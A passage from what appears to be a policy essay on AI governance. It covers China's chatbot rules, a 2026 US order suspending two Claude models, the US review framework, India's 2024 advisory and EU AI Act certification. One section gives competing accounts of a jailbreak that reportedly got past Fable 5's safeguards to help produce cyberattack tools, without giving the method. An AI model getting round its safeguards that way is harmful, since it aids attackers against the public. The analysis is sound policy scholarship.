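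The objection doesn't apply to every part of the regime. A regulator could drop the clause on the national image, keep the tests for privacy, discrimination and the protection of minors, and publish each service's scores. Outsiders could then check its claim to have made chatbots safer, as they can check a medicine regulator's claims. At present, the political clauses weaken the evidence that the other rules make chatbots safer. If an approved assistant gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, reports of it could count as "false and harmful information" or as a threat to social stability, and other approved assistants might decline to discuss them.

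## The US order against two Claude models and the review framework that followed

In June 2026 the US government took two Claude models off the market with a confidential letter, and in August it completed a review framework for later models but did not publish it. Developers in China, by contrast, can read the rules their chatbots have to pass. The officials behind both US decisions answer to an elected president, so the American case starts with more input legitimacy than the Chinese one. They defended the letter on security grounds, which raises the question of how long an emergency excuses a government from giving reasons.

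### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed officials. The White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. It invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order on 21 May, but Trump called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing.

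Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It tells several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

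Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until trusted partners get the model, though some press reports described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have a model to themselves, so a company and the government could agree never to release it widely. Developers are also the only outside group with a part in designing the framework, which leaves out smaller competitors and the people who will use the models.

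Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing on 26 May, supported review even in its 90-day form. They accepted that it would delay launches and let officials pick winners. But they argued that without a settled process the government would still get access to models, through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and that the White House would have to improvise under pressure if a dangerous model appeared. The White House did improvise 17 days later, while the agencies were still designing the framework.

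### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June order covered two models Anthropic had just released. Claude Mythos 5 is a different model from April's Mythos Preview, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

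Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Other Claude models remained available.

Commerce didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Two days later Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) sent the department a list of questions, starting with a request to name every law it was relying on.

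On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", that appropriate safeguards were in place, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick also kept the right to change the licence requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5, the model that ordinary people used, remained unavailable.

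Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

OpenAI had meanwhile faced a milder form of the same control. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

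### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and showed it to the government, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made Fable 5 capable of producing a working cyber weapon. On this account, the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, against a company that had put its consumer product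 ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known software weaknesses. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses without a jailbreak. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic doubts that any company can yet block every narrow jailbreak, and said that recalling models over one would stop all new releases industry-wide.

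Anthropic's statement doesn't mention the earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 that Sacks described. The technical dispute would have been easier to settle, because testers with security clearance could have given Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same tasks, compared the results within days, and published a one-line finding without revealing any method of attack.

Both sides also had interests at stake. Anthropic was losing business every day, and the administration was already in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had excluded from its work earlier in the year. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic, although a request before launch does a company far less harm than a recall. Amazon's reported role also somewhat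 supports the government's case, since Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm about the company's main product.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

US export law covers software and technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore treats the tool as familiar but calls the breadth of its use against Anthropic unprecedented.

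Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

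Most lawyers' doubts concern what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. A chatbot user sends a question and gets text back, while the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

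The government could reply that access to a model can amount to access to its technology, because a rival laboratory can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the reply weak. The export rules already exempt the machine-readable form of a program when a company releases it to a foreigner inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make the program controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot controlled technology.

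The order also covered many more people than the rule it was based on. Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian using Fable 5 to write a contract. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for responding with a worldwide rule.

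Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's legal position and thinks its authority is plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for making or using a controlled item, and a model's answer could be such information if it helped someone build an attack tool. But this reasoning would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all access. To defend the ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, so the legal argument also depends on the disputed jailbreak.

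No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained afterwards that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion could probably have argued for continuing, because US courts can keep hearing a case after the government stops the conduct at issue if it might start again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the controls.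 But a small company has little reason to pay for more litigation once its product works again.

### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House declined to release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

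On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions for security, but asks to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. It argues that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress couldn't write good law without seeing how the existing process works.

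Many critics say the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that after the June letter no developer can treat a government request as optional. It imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuses the Democratic National Committee. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar view by 26 June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

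This is a reasonable inference from very few cases. One company suffered a recall and another delayed a launch, and nobody outside government and the companies knows what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. A company can also choose to cooperate because government testers may find dangerous flaws that its own staff missed, and because a launch that officials have cleared is less likely to end in another recall.

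On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the Accord's first dates. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,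 points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord is more open than the framework, because the White House published its commitments and people can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time. It could make models safer, which would help its output legitimacy. But it binds the companies and not the government's decisions. An auditor who finds a model safe cannot stop Commerce from banning it, and the Accord does not require officials to give reasons for a ban.

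### The argument from security

The argument for letting officials act as they did in June goes roughly as follows. A model that helps people break into computers can do great harm within hours of reaching a hostile intelligence service, and no later ruling can undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. The evidence is itself a method of attack, so publishing it would spread the danger. Congress takes months to pass a law, and judges don't follow cyber threats from day to day. So only the executive can act in time, and it must be free to act first and explain afterwards.

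The US order fits Scharpf's output test better than most of China's filtering does. People can be hacked with the help of a chatbot they don't use, so their own choices can't protect them, and neither can any single company that expects its rivals to keep selling. The order also has a democratic basis, since Congress passed the 2018 act to let Commerce move quickly. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

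But the June order was a poor fit for the danger. It left American criminals legally free to use Fable 5, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, foreign attackers could switch to another product. The order also took the models away from people who use them to find and repair weaknesses, and Axios reports that allied countries' defences suffered. The order may have prevented some attacks, but the government has published no evidence that it did.

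Urgency also fades with time. It can explain why a letter arrived without warning on a Friday evening, but not why Commerce still hadn't given its reasons in public a week later. It doesn't apply to a framework that agencies had 60 days to write.

### What US courts require of censors

US courts have dealt for decades with officials who decide in advance what the public may see. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him, though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so a board is likely to care less about free expression than a court would. He also reasoned that if suing is slow or expensive,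 exhibitors will give up and the board's decision will be final. The Court therefore allowed advance review of films only with safeguards.

| What the Court required in 1965 | The letter of 12 June | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| The censor must prove that the public may not see the film | Anthropic had to seek a licence, without knowing the details of the danger | The NSA decides which models are covered, by a classified test |
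| Any ban before a court rules must be brief, with a fixed limit | No end date | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, with no limit on the wait for the public |
| A court must rule promptly | No court ruled | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court |

It is uncertain whether these safeguards legally bind Commerce. Film censors judged what a film expressed, while Commerce was worried about what a model could do. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city's permits for large events in parks didn't need the safeguards, because the rules didn't depend on what people said there. Courts also haven't decided how far the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers. Foreigners abroad generally can't invoke the US Constitution, though Americans who lost access to Fable 5 could.

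The closest precedent supports the opposite conclusion. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his code, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied the film safeguards and ruled for him, partly because the licensing rules set no firm deadline and gave applicants no access to a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any final decision, which left the legal question open, as in Legion's case.

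The Export Control Reform Act makes the problem worse by exempting decisions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would be much harder to win in court by arguing that Commerce got the facts wrong, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court rejected a defence similar to one that could be made of the framework, that safeguards don't matter because participation is voluntary. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited them. The Court treated this as censorship. By that standard, whether the framework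 is voluntary depends largely on what officials told OpenAI in June, and on whether anyone mentioned Anthropic.

Even where the safeguards don't apply as law, they are a good measure of throughput legitimacy. They also leave room for real emergencies, because the government may block first as long as it goes to court soon afterwards. When the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to customs seizures of obscene pictures in 1971, it gave officials 14 days to start proceedings and the court 60 more to finish them. Under those limits, Commerce would have had to file its case against Fable 5 by 26 June, the day Lutnick sent his second letter. A judge might still not have ruled before the controls ended on 30 June, so the safeguards might not have shortened the shutdown. But officials would have known on 12 June that a judge would examine their evidence within weeks.

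The security argument relies on secrecy being a bigger obstacle than it is. US judges regularly read classified evidence in private. In an emergency the attorney general can start wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a court's approval, but must apply for it within seven days. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled on a case in which the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company, on security grounds, to give up its wind farms near a US naval site. The court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified part of its evidence and let it respond. A similar rule in June would have kept the details of the jailbreak secret while giving Anthropic something specific to answer.

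Several people in the dispute want roughly this kind of system. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step within existing law. Commerce would publish a technical category for models above a certain capability, so that every developer knows the threshold. None of these proposals would have required the government to leave a dangerous model online on 12 June.

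### India's advisory of March 2024

India had tried to require permission for AI models two years earlier. In February 2024 Google's Gemini, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, gave an answer that offended the government, and a junior minister accused Google of breaking the law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory. It told them to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested, to label the answers as possibly wrong, and to report back within 15 days.

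The advisory failed the film safeguards about as badly as the American letter did. It set no test for permission and no deadline for granting it, and the ministry named no statute that clearly authorised it to license AI models. The motive was worse, because officials acted after a chatbot gave an unwelcome answer about the head of government. The advisory therefore resembled the political clauses in China's rules more than a defence against hackers.

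But people could read the advisory, and within days founders and investors protested that it would crush small companies. The minister replied that it was aimed at large platforms and didn't apply to start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a new advisory that dropped both the permission requirement and the report. Companies could now offer an untested model as long as they labelled it as possibly unreliable.

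The United States couldn't simply copy India's use of warning labels, because a label would do little against a model that can write attack software. It could more easily follow India in publishing its rule. Indian companies could object to the permission requirement because they knew what it was, but a small American developer that wants to object to the NSA's threshold cannot find out whether its model is above it.

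## The European Union's certification of high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists the uses of AI it restricts, so a small developer can check whether the law restricts its product. The elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states agreed on the Act after three years of debate, which gives it much more input legitimacy than a confidential letter. But many of its requirements are vague. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a private committee is writing the technical standards that will define that word. The legitimacy of the European system therefore depends on whether elected lawmakers can hand part of their right to decide to experts.

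### Which uses the Act bans and which it certifies

The Act mostly regulates what people do with AI. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, traces this approach to a 2021 proposal by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. Systems outside these categories, such as spam filters, need no clearance.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned these uses:

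- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause serious harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
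- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a list of dates from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The regulation sets out why the bans are a justified limit on free expression and how narrow they are. A general image generator breaks the rule only if it foreseeably produces such pictures and its maker hasn't taken reasonable precautions. The US Commerce Department published no comparable reasoning for its order against Anthropic.

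Chatbots generally fall under limited risk, so their makers have to tell people they are talking to a machine. The general-purpose models behind them have separate rules, which depend on how capable the model is. Unlike in China, no regulator in the EU has to approve a chatbot before the public can use it.

A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a medical device, or because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. A system in these areas is exempt if it does only a narrow task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, unless it profiles people. The maker decides whether the exemption applies, but must record its reasoning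 and register the system. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to classify systems.

### How job-screening software gets its CE mark

The CE mark is the pair of letters on toys and phone chargers by which a maker declares that a product meets EU law. Imagine a company in Dublin that sells software for ranking job applicants. Once the rules apply, it will have to do the following:

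1. It classifies the product. Annex III names software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and ranking people involves profiling them, so the software is high-risk. If it also reads emotions from video interviews, the company has to remove that feature now, without waiting for the other rules, because the Commission interprets the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering recruitment.
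2. It lists the risks to applicants' health, safety and rights, reduces them, and judges whether what remains is acceptable.
3. It checks the training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. It may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this check if no other data will do, and must delete the data afterwards.
4. It builds in automatic logs and a way for a recruiter to overrule the ranking, and it tells employers how accurate the software is and where it fails.
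5. It sets up a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) and compiles the technical documentation.
6. It checks its own work against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the software in a public EU database.

AI systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act can go on sale without an outside examination, except for some biometric systems, such as face recognition. These may need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, but their makers can certify them themselves if they fully apply the EU's official standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the checks in their own product laws, which will also cover the AI inside them.

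The CE mark on hiring software is therefore the maker's own declaration that the product meets the rules. National authorities can inspect the software, demand its documents, order it off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played in the decision and complain to the authority. But applicants cannot choose a different program, and few could tell from a rejection that the ranking was wrong.

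The company has to repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the software, unless it planned and documented the change at the first assessment. A company that describes its plans broadly may therefore be able to make more changes without a new assessment. Older products are also exempt while their design stays the same. For example, a company that starts selling a hiring system before the rules apply can keep selling that model without certification.

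An employer might use a general chatbot to rank the CVs instead of a specialist product. Under Article 25, this can make the employer the provider, with all the duties above. Under the same article, the chatbot's maker would normally have to give the employer documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

### The dates now in force

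The certification duties in these six steps are not compulsory yet, although the ban on inferring emotions at work already applies. Lawmakers postponed the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
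| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the eight listed areas, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The Commission can point to what certification is meant to achieve. But a case for output legitimacy would need evidence that certified hiring software treats applicants better, and nobody can have that evidence before 2028.

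### Who writes the standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. They can still show that it doesn't. A company may ignore the standards, but then it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and persuade an inspector, so most companies will probably follow them.

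CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, seven Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law but don't write the drafts. Anyone from a member country can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then vote, and the Commission checks the resulting standard before citing it.

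By early December 2026 the committee had one standard in force. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for the quality management system in step 5 above. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. It concerns how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a poor ranking tool. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry only in May 2026, as did the draft on logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the logging standard's publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the hiring rules begin.

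### The case for leaving it to specialists

Judging safety takes technical knowledge that most voters and members of parliament lack, such as how many test cases are enough to show that a ranking tool works. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the best-known case for delegating such questions in the 1990s, notably in *Regulating Europe* (1996). Politicians have to win the next election, so they are tempted to bend a rule that would hurt a factory in a marginal seat, and businesses and consumers can't rely on their long-term promises. An independent regulator with a fixed mandate can keep to the rule. Parliament still controls the regulator by setting its goals in a statute, and the regulator must give reasons that courts can review.

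Majone limited the argument to policies that aim to leave everyone better off, such as keeping dangerous products out of shops. He argued that policies that take from one group to give to another need the support of an elected majority.

Much of JTC 21's work fits this account. The format of a log, for example, is a technical matter, and getting it right disadvantages no group of applicants. The committee also works under some supervision. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and told the committee where they fell short. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, could not substitute for the European one, because it defines risk in a fundamentally different way from the Act.

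The Commission has become more willing to accept this role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, that it was "not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with the Court of Justice's 2016 James Elliott judgment, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Commission replied that it had that duty but had no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements.

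### How much unequal error is acceptable

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this division of labour. They argued that the standards bodies would do the real rule-making and would have to settle questions of value that lawmakers had left open. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna argued that the standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

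Hiring software shows what they had in mind. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for technical jobs, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women have the experience required. The software shortlists 80 per cent of the suitable applicants and wrongly shortlists 10 per cent of the others, with exactly the same error rates for both sexes. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 320 | 160 |
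| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 60 | 80 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 38% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 84% | 67% |

The software treats the sexes equally in that a suitable woman has the same chance of being shortlisted as a suitable man, but it shortlists a much smaller share of women overall. The women's rate is 63 per cent of the men's. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of discrimination, but EU law has no such figure. If the company lowers the bar for women until the shares match, more unsuitable women get through. Raising it until a shortlisted woman is as likely to be suitable as a shortlisted man means rejecting more suitable women. While fewer women than men have the experience, and the software still makes mistakes, no setting satisfies all three measures of equal treatment.

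Choosing between the measures depends on what applicants owe each other, and statisticians have no special authority on that. The committee can't easily avoid the choice. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should be worded clearly enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce their tests. If the committee picks a measure and a limit, it decides a question of fairness for every applicant in the EU, but if it only tells makers to test for bias and document the result, it leaves that decision to each maker. By Majone's own limit, neither the committee nor the makers should have the last word, because these errors distribute jobs between groups. Political philosophers have a more basic objection, that expertise alone gives nobody a right to rule.

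### Who sits on the committee

Majone was defending regulators who are independent of the industry they regulate, but JTC 21 includes people who work for that industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 of the committee's 143 members, or 55 per cent, came from companies or consultancies (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society made up 9 per cent.

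The Commission disputes that industry dominates. It cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, since the companies' share falls to 54 of 143, or 38 per cent, if the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count described themselves as independent. But consultants can have AI companies for clients, so whether industry dominates depends largely on whom they work for.

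Outsiders can't find out who employs the committee's experts. The questionnaire's results are on an online platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use what they heard in meetings. China is more open about this, since its national standard for chatbots names the organisations that drafted it.

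There is good reason to include industry in drafting the standards. The people who know how hiring software fails mostly work for companies that make or buy it, and employers who buy it have as much interest as anyone in honest accuracy figures. But the Ombudsman asked the Commission about applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission answered that such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This amounts to conceding that some of the people drafting the standards have a conflict of interest, which makes it more important to know who they are.

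### The 2024 ruling on access to standards

Until recently the public often had to pay to read harmonised standards, because standards bodies hold the copyright and sell copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It reasoned that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires that people can find out what the law is. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

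The ruling gave people access to the standards on request. In October, the European Commission (2024) acknowledged that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's law on access to documents. A rejected job applicant can now request the quality management standard, but she will have to wait for the standards more relevant to her case.

The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, points out that the Court left this question open. If the Commission is right, citizens can read the rule on acceptable error but not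 the committee's reasons for choosing it. That would fall short of Majone's own conditions, which included published reasons.

### Bringing in civil society

EU law gives four organisations a recognised place in standard-setting, to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. All four follow JTC 21's work. The trade union confederation, ETUC, has led a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The small-business organisation chairs the group that is drafting the risk management standard. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

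The EU pays the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this covers their work on all standards, from toys to machinery. The small-business organisation receives €1.65 million of it. The national bodies cast the votes, and the Commission admits that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold the four organisations back.

A temporary exception for the delayed AI standards has also weakened the public enquiry, which is how most other people can comment. Under this exception, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the national bodies can skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. The standard could therefore take legal effect before the committee answers an equality group's objection to the limit on unequal errors. If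 a consultation counts as input only when the answers can change the decision, this kind of enquiry gives people almost no say.

On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry that Corporate Europe Observatory had prompted. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards' substance. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. These findings are fair on the evidence, but the inquiry examined whether the Commission did its job properly, not whether a standards committee should be deciding questions of fairness at all.

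The Act already has a way to separate the two kinds of question. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate, and representatives of the member states' governments vote on them. The standards committee could decide how to measure a hiring tool's errors, and the common specifications could fix how far those errors may differ between groups. Ministers would have to defend the figure in public. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A single limit might not suit both warehouse jobs and nursing, so the specifications would need several. But without common specifications, the makers of hiring software will set their own limits wherever the standards leave room.

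## The US rule on neutral AI and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

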